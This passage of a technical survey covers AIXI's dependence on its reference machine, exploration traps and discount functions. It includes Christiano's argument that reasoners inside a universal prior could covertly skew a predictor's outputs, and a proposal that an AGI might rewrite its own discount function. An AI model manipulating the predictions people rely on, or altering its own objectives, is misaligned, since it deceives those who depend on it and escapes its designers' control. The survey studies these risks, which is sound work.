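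A similar argument shows that any computable policy π scores close to the maximum on some machine. On a machine that is dogmatic about π, AIXI has the maximum score by construction and behaves almost exactly like π, so π scores almost as high. Leike and Hutter point out that π could be the policy of doing nothing. Legg and Hutter expected the scores of highly intelligent agents to change little between simple reference machines. They can be right only if their notion of a simple machine excludes machines like these.

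Consistent with these results, Genewein and colleagues write that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. AIXI is optimal in this sense on every reference machine, but which policy is optimal depends on the machine.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever machine defines its universal prior. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

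If a rival policy does better in at least one environment than the constant policy that always plays up, the two must choose different actions after some history, at a point where future rewards still count. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that first reproduces the percepts of that history. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent plays up, and 0 forever otherwise. The constant policy does better there, so the rival does not do at least as well in every environment. Every policy has such buddy environments, and they are simple enough that the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments. Leike later extended the result to policies that choose their actions at random.

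Leike and Hutter also consider a weighted version of the criterion, balanced Pareto optimality, but it is equivalent to having the highest Legg-Hutter score, so it depends on the machine. They conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the prior, and call AIXI a "relative theory" in their abstract. Hutter had written that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike quotes this expectation in his thesis and says the new results seriously challenge it.

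### Where a dogmatic prior loses its hold

Leike and Hutter designed these machines to cause problems for AIXI, and say we should consider the machines unnatural. They prove that dogmatic machines exist and that the definition of AIXI does not exclude them, but not that any programming language in use is dogmatic.

The dogmatic prior also requires the policy it enforces to yield some reward. If the left lever yielded only 0.005, the value of obeying would be below ε = 0.01 and the theorem would no longer apply. The agent might then try the right lever, because it would give up little reward by doing so. One positive reward after a deviation would rule out the punishing environment, because ν assigns that reward probability zero.

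A very short horizon can also prevent dogmatism. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit of a sequence, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it considers only the next reward. This fits the theorem's condition that π's value stay above ε. With a long horizon, that value includes later correct predictions, which deviating would put at risk. With a horizon of one cycle, it falls below ε whenever the agent has learned that π's next prediction will be wrong.

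Restricting the class of environments can remove the threat altogether. In ergodic Markov environments, which have finitely many states, every policy eventually reaches every state, so no action can lead to permanent punishment. A Bayesian agent with a growing horizon becomes strongly optimal in these environments. Leike stresses that the agent's mixture must be restricted to this class. An ordinary AIXI placed in such an environment can get stuck, because it still assigns weight to punishing environments outside the class. Even an agent with the restricted mixture can get stuck if its horizon is bounded, because a long enough punishment can deter it as much as a permanent one.

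### Exploration as a remedy

Agents that explore more than AIXI eventually test a dogma. In the example with ε = 0.01, finding out whether the punishment is real would give an agent about 0.08 bits of information on average, so BayesExp deviates once its exploration threshold has fallen low enough. A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment without the punishment about once in a hundred draws, and then acts as if the threat did not exist. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis it still considers possible, so the threat has little effect on it from the start. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* notes that optimism achieves even weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments.

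Extra exploration can lose an agent a lot of reward. Leike gives an example with a row of levers. The first always gives a reward slightly below 1, one of the n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. A Bayesian agent with a suitable discount rate settles for the first lever. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries about half of the others before it finds the best one. With 1,000 other levers and a reward of 0.999 from the first, the Bayesian agent loses about 1 unit of reward over 1,000 cycles and the Thompson sampler loses about 500. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves that Thompson sampling's average loss per cycle tends to zero, but it assumes that the environment allows the agent to recover from its mistakes.

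Without that assumption, exploration can be fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* proves that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes every possible event or loses the ability to cause it. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action after n attempts. In another environment, identical up to that point, the next attempt would lead to maximal reward forever. An agent that never makes that attempt is not asymptotically optimal there, so it has to try everything infinitely often. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent.

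The paper describes AIXI's willingness to stop exploring as "reasonable behavior". In one of its examples, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The prior probability that this cycle never comes is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 in the first cycle raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries action 1 in cycle 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will ever give one falls to 1/103, and another attempt is no longer worthwhile. This agent stops exploring because of what it has observed, while a dogmatic agent may never explore at all. Both decisions depend on the prior, and neither agent can distinguish a false threat from a real one without taking the risk.

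As an alternative, the paper proposes Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to defer. If its effective horizon is bounded, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simulated environment where some mistakes were irreversible, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents. Exploring through a mentor makes Mentee less dependent on the reference machine, but someone has to choose a mentor who avoids the traps.

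### What AIXI's successors need from the prior

Recent successors of AIXI usually rely on a condition called a grain of truth, which requires the agent's prior to give positive weight to the truth. This condition is hard to meet when the truth includes the agent's own behaviour, because that behaviour depends on the prior. The known solutions use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device.

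An agent with a grain of truth can still be dogmatic. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict their own actions as well as their percepts. With a grain of truth, they converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs. A dogmatic agent can meet this description because its beliefs about what happens when it obeys are accurate, it never tests its beliefs about what happens when it disobeys, and obeying is the best response given both sets of beliefs.

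Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and several colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. The original argument that it comes to perform as well as AIXI requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a condition on behaviour other than its own. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments meets this condition.

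*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) replaces the condition with random exploration. The paper introduces AIQI, the first agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments without modelling its environment. For each available action, AIQI predicts how much reward it will collect over the next H cycles if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. Its behaviour improves as its predictions improve. Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the best value still available eventually stays within any chosen tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas allow τ = 0.001 and H = 66.

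The proof needs a grain of truth, which means that the prior must give the correct predictions some weight, however small. A tiny weight can delay AIQI, and the theorem puts no limit on the delay, but it cannot mislead AIQI forever. In this respect AIQI depends less on the reference machine than AIXI does. Like the other agents that explore indefinitely, it has no protection against traps. If it has two actions and one is fatal, with τ = 0.001 it takes the fatal action with a probability of at least 0.0005 in every cycle, even if it correctly predicts the outcome, so its chance of surviving 10,000 cycles is below 1 per cent.

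## Is there a neutral reference machine?

The machines that make AIXI dogmatic look contrived. A rule that excluded them would answer much of Leike and Hutter's criticism, as long as it didn't depend on opinions about which machines are natural. Theorists have tried comparing machines with one another, choosing the smallest machine, and letting background knowledge or data make up for a poor choice.

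### Short translators in both directions

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives a simple example of an unnatural machine. Let the string s record a million tosses of a fair coin. On an ordinary machine (U_nice), s almost certainly has no short program, so a random program prints it with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, prints s when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, U_bad skips that bit and runs the rest as U_nice would. U_bad can therefore run every program U_nice can, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

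U_bad needs one extra bit to run U_nice's programs. U_nice needs about a million extra bits to behave like U_bad, because the translator has to contain s. If we require short translators to and from U_nice, we exclude U_bad. But someone who took U_bad as the standard would exclude U_nice, since the test uses the same two translators either way. The test groups similar machines together, but it can't show which group is the natural one.

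### Machines that simulate one another

Müller tried to use the difference between the two translators. If unnatural machines are hard to simulate, machines that simulate one another at random should rarely end up simulating U_bad.

Müller turns this idea into a random walk between universal machines. Feeding one bit to a machine turns it into another machine, which handles all further input as the original would have after that bit. At least one of the two possible bits always leads to a universal machine. If both do, the walk follows one of them by coin toss, and if only one does, the walk follows that one. He hoped that the share of time spent at each machine would settle to fixed proportions in the long run, called a stationary distribution. One could then average the priors of all universal machines, using these proportions as weights, without having to choose a single machine.

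The idea works for a toy version with two machines. Suppose that in each round U_nice turns into U_bad with probability 1/1,000, and U_bad turns into U_nice with probability 1/2. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so the walk spends 500 times as long at U_nice as at U_bad, or 99.8 per cent of its time, whichever machine it started from.

For the set of all universal machines, Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists. He constructs a sequence of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into a fixed ordinary machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the sequence. Every Mᵢ is universal, because a string of zeros leads to the ordinary machine. But a walk at M₁ moves on to M₂ with probability 1/2, from there to M₃ with probability 3/4, and from there to M₄ with probability 7/8. The probability that it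 follows the sequence forever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289

So a walk that starts at M₁ has at least a 28 per cent chance of never returning. Since every universal machine can simulate M₁, the walk eventually leaves any given machine for good. Each machine's long-run share is therefore zero, so the shares cannot add up to one.

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine resets to a fixed universal machine whenever a certain word appears in its input. If the word is 10 bits long, the walk spends at least 1/1,024 of its time at that machine. But the distribution depends on which word and machine someone chooses.

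### Renaming and grue

Müller also gives a more general argument. Relabelling the outputs of a set of machines, using any computable rule that pairs each string with exactly one other, doesn't change how the machines turn into one another. So if the original set has a stationary distribution, the relabelled set has one too, in which each string has the probability that its counterpart had before. The construction gives no reason to prefer the original labels. If a set already contains every relabelled version of its machines, each string must have the same probability as infinitely many others, so every string has probability zero.

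Müller illustrates relabelling with a box of gas. One physicist might describe the gas by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, while another might list the velocities first. A computable rule translates between the two descriptions, but their complexities can differ. Müller concludes that every attempt to make complexity independent of the machine must fail because it faces this ambiguity. His theorems cover only the random walk. The wider conclusion depends on the assumption that no way of describing things is better than another, and anyone who rejects that assumption needs a reason other than program length for preferring one description.

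The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a closely related problem in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald that people have seen is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions for the next one. The first hypothesis seems simpler, but in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if observed and green otherwise, "green" has the longer definition: grue if observed, and bleen if not.

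In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) applies Goodman's problem to universal Turing machines. In Python, a two-line program prints 0 forever, while printing ten 0s and then 1s forever takes about six lines. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second sequence has the shorter program. One can build such a machine from an ordinary one by flipping every output bit after the tenth, which is one of Müller's relabellings. On this machine, the two-line program prints ten 0s and then 1s forever.

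Suppose the program lengths differ by 20 bits and these two sequences are the only candidates. After ten 0s, a predictor using the ordinary machine gives odds of about a million to one that the next bit is 0, and a predictor using the gruesome machine gives the same odds that it is 1. The eleventh bit rules out one of the sequences, but on another machine the flipping starts after the hundredth bit, or the millionth. However much data a predictor has seen, there is a universal machine that would lead it to predict a change in the pattern at the next bit.

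### Small machines

The gruesome machine appears to be an ordinary machine with an extra instruction, which suggests choosing the smallest machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which tries to turn the Legg-Hutter measure into a working test, acknowledges that no universal machine is canonical and uses a very simple one. It also considers a complex machine that resembles the real world and, as a compromise, one with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Each would be a sensible basis for a test, but they could rank limited agents differently.

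Which machine is smallest depends on what one counts. A Turing machine can often manage with fewer internal states if it has more symbols, so the machine with the fewest states need not have the fewest symbols. Counting the characters in a machine's definition requires a language, and the result depends on which language one chooses. For example, a programmer who works on the gruesome machine would describe the ordinary machine as the one with an extra instruction.

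A preference for small machines still helps rule out machines like U_bad, which is large by any usual measure because its definition has to include a million random bits. But a machine that is dogmatic about always taking action 0 can have a short definition. In the example with two levers, one bit of program length determined whether AIXI ever tried the right lever, so a rough preference for small machines would not settle what the agent does.

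### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior usually reply to Goodman's problem that the choice of universal machine matters less and less as data arrive. Universal machines can simulate one another, so anything possible under one machine's prior is also possible under another's. By a theorem from Bayesian statistics, the largest disagreement between two such priors then tends to zero as the data grow, with probability 1 under either prior. (Neth assumes here that the priors have been adjusted so that their probabilities add up to one.)

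Defenders also have a standard reply to the complaint that no computer can calculate these priors. They say a computer can approximate them, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that defenders can't use both replies together, because approximations need not converge.

His argument relies on a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior, the construction builds a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which the prior gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the prior is, yet the prior never predicts it better than chance and gives the whole sequence probability zero. Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable pattern, and two priors may rule out different ones.

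For example, predictor A treats every sequence as tosses of a fair coin. If ties go to 0, Putnam's construction produces 0s forever. Predictor B starts with half its weight on the fair coin and half on endless 0s. After ten 0s, B gives the next 0 a probability of 99.95 per cent, while A gives it 1/2 however many 0s have come before.

If all acceptable approximations had to rule out the same things, they would converge, but they would also all miss some of the same computable patterns, and the universal prior was supposed to cover every one. Neth considers another solution, in which someone could adopt an incomputable prior as their real opinion and use computable approximations only to report it. He replies that a physical agent can plausibly hold only a computable prior, though he grants that it is difficult to say what having a prior requires.

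People who use AIXI as a theoretical ideal can accept that it is incomputable, so Neth's dilemma is less pressing for them than for someone who wants to build a predictor. But the convergence they can still rely on is between predictions made from the same data, so two AIXIs with different reference machines can still behave differently.

### What simplicity contributes

Another defence of the universal prior appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the theory, and made a similar point in 2016. Solomonoff's predictor converges to the truth because it gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight, and the proof does not require shorter programs to get more weight.

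Sterkenburg supports this with a theorem that varying the machine in Solomonoff's coin-tossing construction yields the same class of priors as varying the computable weights in an average of the hypotheses. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing weights. The class stays the same even if the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, although a program's probability then depends on which bits it contains as well as how many.

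Some preference is unavoidable, as a defender can point out, because the weights of infinitely many hypotheses must have a finite sum. Only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight above one in a million, and later ones must get less and less. But this doesn't determine which hypotheses come first, and on U_bad a string of a million random bits comes first.

Sterkenburg also questions the advice to treat Solomonoff's prior as a "gold standard" and approximate it as well as possible. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and computing limits. The advice therefore rules out no computable method until someone picks a machine, and he thinks that arguments for a particular machine would look suspiciously like arguments for particular assumptions about the data.

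### Background knowledge in an oracle

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that simplicity depends on the language. They replace simplicity with accessibility, which depends on what an observer already has. For example, the phrase "text of *Hamlet*" adequately describes the play to a reader who has a copy, but a reader without one may need the whole text.

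Ebtekar and colleagues fix one reference machine U and give it a second input tape, called an oracle, containing the observer's background knowledge, q. Programs can read q, but it doesn't count toward their length. An observer who prefers another machine can store an interpreter for it on the oracle tape. A program for that machine then needs only a fixed lookup routine and the interpreter's address added to it to run on U. In their code, the number one million takes 39 bits, so a short address can replace an interpreter of any length.

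They measure a predictor's loss as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the data, so a probability of 1/8 means a loss of 3 bits. For any data x and any rival predictor with program p, they prove that

loss of the universal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + c

where I(p : x) is the information about x that p contains and q does not, and c is a constant that depends only on U. If a rival's program contains 400 bits of information about the test answers, it can win by about 400 bits. If it contains endless random bits unrelated to the data, they give it no advantage. A companion theorem shows that a short program can't be expected to create information about the data that q lacks.

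This is a reason not to worry much about U in prediction. It also moves most of the choice into q, because observers with different background knowledge have different priors. Ebtekar and colleagues intend this shift, and they do not claim to have found a neutral U. They note that one can choose U to keep their constants small.

The guarantee is much weaker for an agent. The theorem compares predictors on the same data, but an agent's actions affect the data it receives. A dogmatic machine adds only a few bits to a predictor's loss, yet it can keep AIXI following one policy.

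### What more data can and cannot fix

Genewein and colleagues suggest that training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data as possible from interesting sources may remedy a poor reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, similarly propose giving the predictor all available background knowledge before the sequence it has to predict. This works well for many biases, because enough evidence outweighs any finite shift in the prior odds.

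Data cannot decide between hypotheses that agree on all of it, however. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with a function f whose inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose we observe f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and have to predict f(0). The rule f(x) = x gives 0. But the rule

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits equally well if we keep only the remainder after division by 19, and it gives 9. In all, 19^16 functions fit the three observations, and exactly 19^15 of them support each possible value of f(0). Experience with earlier problems doesn't break the tie, because the same counting argument applies to a list of problems: every possible next problem is compatible with all the previous ones. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that any learner that makes meaningful predictions must begin with a bias that doesn't come from data.

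A dogmatic agent has the same difficulty, and it is harder to remove. Suppose AIXI reads a huge corpus before its first action. The punishing environment can assign the corpus the same probability as the original mixture does, so reading it leaves the agent as sure of the punishment as before. Records of other people who pulled the right lever unharmed would refute the hypothesis that everyone who pulls it is punished, but not the hypothesis that only this agent is.

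*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* states that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly with any reference machine if they can first train on sample environments. Leike and Hutter's later theorem is a problem for this claim. Training would help a dogmatic AIXI only if the agent deviated from its favoured policy, but it expects punishment for deviating during training too.

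### The subjective Bayesian reply

Some philosophers see no need for a neutral machine. On the subjective Bayesian view, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, rational people must have consistent probabilities and update them on evidence, but they may start with any consistent probabilities. A reference machine is then a way of stating one's assumptions, and reasonable people may state different ones. Neth notes that his dilemma creates no new problem for this view. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves argue that a subjective interpretation of probability is the most relevant one for universal induction.

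This is a good answer for someone who wants to make predictions or decisions from their own beliefs, and it fits Leike and Hutter's description of AIXI as a relative theory. It works less well for the Legg-Hutter measure, which was meant to give one score per agent, because two evaluators could rank the same policies in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

### Reasoners inside the prior

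Even if researchers agreed on a simple machine, its prior might not be harmless. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that intelligent beings inside simulated worlds could influence the universal prior. Others summarise his argument by calling the prior malign.

Suppose a predictor that uses the universal prior receives a stream of bits from a camera, and people make important decisions based on its predictions. A program that models the stream's true source simulates our universe and then picks out the camera. It must specify the laws of physics, where the camera is, and how to read it. Specifying the camera's location and how to read it may take a long description, because the universe contains an enormous number of other places to read bits from.

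Another program simulates a different universe with simple laws and reads its output from an easily described place there. The program need not describe any inhabitants, since they could evolve from the laws. If the inhabitants worked out that a universal prior gives weight to whatever appears at that place, they might control what appears there to influence worlds where someone relies on such a prior. They would simulate those worlds, copy out the camera's data accurately, and change the prediction when a false one served their purposes.

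The argument depends on which program is shorter. With invented numbers, the honest program might need 300 bits for the laws and 400 to locate the camera, for a total of 700. The other program might need 250 bits for its laws, 100 for the output place and 200 to select this camera from all the streams that its inhabitants choose to copy, for a total of 550. It would then have 2^150 times the weight of the honest program. Most of the saving comes from selection, because the inhabitants copy only streams that matter to someone's decisions, while the honest program has to specify the camera out of every place in the universe.

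Critics object that the honest program could save bits in the same way, by looking only for cameras that inform important decisions. Supporters answer that a program needs extra bits to define "important", whereas intelligent inhabitants can work it out for themselves. Critics also doubt that beings in a computable universe could learn enough about an incomputable prior to manipulate it. Supporters reply that these beings need only a rough idea of which output places are simple and which worlds are worth influencing. The beings might also disagree about what to write, which would divide their influence unless they could bargain.

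A more practical objection is that simulating a universe full of reasoners takes vast computing resources, so a prior that penalises slow programs would give such simulations less weight. That prior would also penalise the direct simulation of our own universe, so the outcome depends on which of the two has faster shortcuts.

Nobody has calculated the program lengths that would settle the question, and they vary with the reference machine. Christiano's argument is therefore a conjecture about what the prior contains, whereas Leike and Hutter proved that dogmatic machines exist. Even if he is right, the usual limit on a predictor's mistakes still applies. If an honest 700-bit program outputs the exact stream, the predictor makes at most 700 mistakes. But the simulated reasoners could choose when those mistakes happen, and in an environment like HeavenHell, one mistake in the first cycle is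 enough to lose an agent all later reward.

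## What do the discount function and the horizon decide?

Even with an agreed reference machine, AIXI has no definite policy until someone decides how much weight to give later rewards. Hutter compared several weightings that might suit an agent in any environment, but remained unsure whether the choice matters only marginally or is a central problem for every AI system that plans ahead. Some weightings make an agent put off its reward forever, even if it knows exactly how its environment works.

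### Lifetimes and time scales

The simplest option is a fixed lifetime of m cycles, which suits an agent whose designers know when they will switch it off. Hutter objects that they usually don't know, because how long people run a system depends on how well it performs.

Geometric discounting, γₜ = αᵗ, needs no end date. Hutter motivates it with the risk of death: if the agent survives each cycle with probability α, it lives to collect a reward t cycles away with probability αᵗ. But α introduces a time scale of 1/(1 − α) cycles. With α = 0.99 the time scale is 100 cycles, and the first 100 cycles hold about 63 per cent of the total weight. With α = 0.999 it is 1,000 cycles. The theory doesn't fix α or the length of a cycle. If α is 0.99, an agent that acts ten times a second has a time scale of 10 seconds, while one that acts once a day has one of about three months.

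The effective horizon allows a comparison between different kinds of discount function. Let Γₖ be the total weight of all rewards from cycle k onwards:

Γₖ = γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂ + …

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon at age k as the smallest h for which Γₖ₊ₕ ≤ ½Γₖ, which is the number of cycles that hold half of the remaining weight. For α = 0.99, it is 69 cycles. Leike allows other thresholds. With the same α, 230 cycles hold 90 per cent of the weight and 459 hold 99 per cent. These figures are the same at every age.

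Hutter notes that looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that every constant horizon is too short for some task. For every α below 1, a Bayesian agent can settle permanently on an inferior lever, as the agent with two levers did.

### Horizons that grow with age

Other discount functions make the agent more far-sighted as it gets older. Under quadratic discounting, γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), the total weight from cycle k onwards is 1/k. This total halves by cycle 2k, so an agent of age k has an effective horizon of k cycles. Hutter finds this appealing because people of age k seldom plan for more than the next k years and nobody has to pick a number of cycles in advance.

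Someone still has to choose the ratio of horizon to age. With a power discount, γₜ = t^(−1−ε), the effective horizon is about (2^(1/ε) − 1) times the agent's age. That multiple is 1 for ε = 1, which behaves like quadratic discounting, 3 for ε = 0.5, and 1,023 for ε = 0.1. Hutter concedes that a multiple far from 1 would need justification. The designers also set the agent's age, so they can make an old agent short-sighted again by resetting its cycle count to 1.

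Hutter prefers the universal discount, γₜ = 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of t. It gives an effective horizon that grows faster than any computable function of age. Hutter argues that a designer who uses this discount can still get a more short-sighted agent by shrinking the later rewards.

The universal discount has no adjustable number, but it depends on the reference machine. Its weights are also uneven. The number 2^1000 has a short program, so a reward in cycle 2^1000 counts far more than a reward in almost any other cycle with a number of similar size. On a machine that prints 2^1000 when its program is the single bit 0, that cycle would have a weight of 1/2, at least as much as all the other cycles together.

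| Discount function | Weight of a reward in cycle t | Effective horizon at age k | At age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | About (m − k)/2 | About 4,500 if m = 10,000 |
| Geometric | αᵗ | ln 2 / ln(1/α) | 69 if α = 0.99 |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | k | 1,000 |
| Power | t^(−1−ε) | About (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | About 3,000 if ε = 0.5 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln² t) | About k² | About 1,000,000 |
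| Universal | 2^(−K(t)) | Grows faster than any computable function | No general method of calculating it |

A theorem in Hutter's 2006 paper suggests that these differences might disappear in the long run. It covers any sequence of rewards and any discount function whose weights never increase and have a finite sum. If the average reward up to cycle m converges as m grows, and the discounted value from cycle k onwards converges as k grows, then the two limits are equal.

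But the limits need not exist. Suppose the rewards are a single 1, then two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, and so on. The average tends to 1/2, and so does the value under quadratic discounting. Under geometric discounting, the value keeps swinging between almost 0 and almost 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the horizon. The theorem also assumes fixed rewards, but agents with different discount functions may act differently and so earn different rewards.

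### The lazy immortal agent

Counting all rewards equally and letting the lifetime grow without limit does not avoid the choice. In Hutter's counterexample, an agent can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work. A day of work gives a reward of 0 and a day of holiday gives 1.

Suppose the agent lives for m days. Its best plan is to work for s days without a break and then take s² days of holiday, with s chosen so that

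s + s² = m

With a lifetime of 110 days, the agent works for 10 days and collects a reward of 100. Alternating between 2 days of work and 4 days of holiday would earn only about 73. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, it works for 100 days and collects 10,000.

The longer the agent's lifetime, the later its holiday begins. In the limit, the agent works forever and collects nothing, which is the worst possible result. Hutter's heading for the example is "Immortal agents are lazy", although the agent never stops working. The agent fails even though it knows the rules from the start. Hutter expects AIXI to learn the rules after a while and then fail in the same way.

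Maximising the average reward over an infinite lifetime doesn't help either. No finite number of cycles affects that average, so an agent could waste its first billion cycles without lowering its score.

A very long finite lifetime avoids the paradox but can still lead to strange behaviour. Hutter suggests that any large enough lifetime m with a short description might do, such as 2^(2^16). In the holiday example, an agent with that lifetime would work for about 2^32768 days, a number with almost 10,000 digits, before taking its first day off.

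### Plans that survive the passage of time

A chess program that always searches a fixed number of moves ahead has a horizon that moves along with it. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that such a horizon can make an agent put off a reward forever. The agent in its example counts only the current reward and the next one. It can collect a single reward in any cycle, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 in the first cycle, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, and so on. In the first cycle, the agent plans to wait and take 2/3 in the second. In the second cycle, it changes its plan and waits for 3/4. It does the same in every later cycle, so it never collects anything.

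A geometric discounter with α = 0.9 does collect. Discounted to the first cycle, the first four options are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and about 0.583, and later ones are worth less. So the agent plans to take 3/4 in the third cycle, and it does so when that cycle comes.

A discount function is time-consistent if an agent that uses it never has reason to abandon its original plan, whatever the environment. To state the condition exactly, let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives in cycle k to a reward in cycle t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a positive constant cₖ with

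d(k, t) = cₖ × d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

In other words, the weights may shrink or grow as the agent ages, but all by the same factor. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking of plans, so the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary. Suppose an agent starts by weighting cycle 10 twice as heavily as cycle 11, and later weights it three times as heavily. The agent can have a reward of 0.4 in cycle 10 or 1 in cycle 11. At first it prefers the 1, because the 0.4 counts for only 0.8. Later it prefers the 0.4, which then counts for 1.2.

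If weights depend only on the delay, t − k, the theorem implies that only geometric discounting is time-consistent, which the economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955. But weights can also depend on the cycle number t itself, as they do in all the functions in the table above, so those functions are all time-consistent. A quadratic discounter looks further ahead as it ages, but the relative weights of any two future cycles stay the same. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter argue that age-dependent functions are the best models of many agents, particularly humans.

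Time consistency therefore rules out some choices without selecting one. Lattimore and Hutter also show that small violations do little harm. Judged by its original weights, the agent loses at most about the sum of the changes in its weights from one cycle to the next, so rounding errors in a geometric discount have little effect. Cutting off a consistent discount function at a fixed depth is also fairly safe if the depth is large enough. Lattimore and Hutter think serious problems are rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward endless waiting.

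### A hyperbolic reversal

Hyperbolic discounting is a common model of human impatience. Its simplest form weights a reward by 1/(1 + delay). Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 in one cycle or 15 in the next.

| When the agent compares them | Value of 10 | Value of 15 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cycles before the 10 is due | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 | 15/7 ≈ 2.14 | 15 |
| One cycle before | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 | Neither |
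| When the 10 is due | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | 10 |

Five cycles ahead, the agent plans to wait for the 15. When the 10 becomes available, it takes the 10. A geometric discounter never switches like this, because each extra cycle of delay multiplies a reward's value by α. At every distance, it prefers the 15 if α is above 2/3 and the 10 if α is below. Many people behave like the hyperbolic agent. Lattimore and Hutter cite a study in which people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

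Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that an agent with such preferences is rational by economists' usual standards, which require only that it have complete and coherent preferences at each moment and act on them. They point out that Paul Samuelson, who introduced geometric discounting in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. Since most ways of discounting are time-inconsistent, they expect an advanced AI to be inconsistent if its preferences emerge unpredictably from its code or come from human brains.

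Such an AI might rewrite its own discount function. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent with the weight 1/(1 + delay) could change it to 1/(1 + delay + m), where m is the number of cycles since the change. If the agent in the example makes this change five cycles before the 10 is due, then m = 5 when the choice arrives. The 10 is still worth 10/6 and the 15 is still worth 15/7, so the agent waits for the 15. The new function meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition because it fixes the relative weight of every future cycle. It also fixes the agent's impatience at the moment of the change, so the result depends on when the agent makes it.

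A discount function can also express a belief about survival. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, hyperbolic discounting is optimal under a particular assumption about when a task will end. Suppose an agent thinks it has a chance of 1/(1 + t) of still running after t cycles. At the start, it discounts hyperbolically and plans to wait for the 15. If it is still running after five cycles, its chance of surviving one more is, by Bayes' rule, (1/7)/(1/6) = 6/7. The 15 is then worth about 12.9, more than the 10, so the agent keeps to its plan. It would reverse its choice only if it restarted the original curve in every cycle without updating on its survival so far.

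### Playing against one's future selves

An agent that cannot change its discount function may still know that its preferences will shift. Lattimore and Hutter treat its choices as a game with one player for each cycle. Each player chooses one action and judges the whole sequence of rewards using its own cycle's discount weights.

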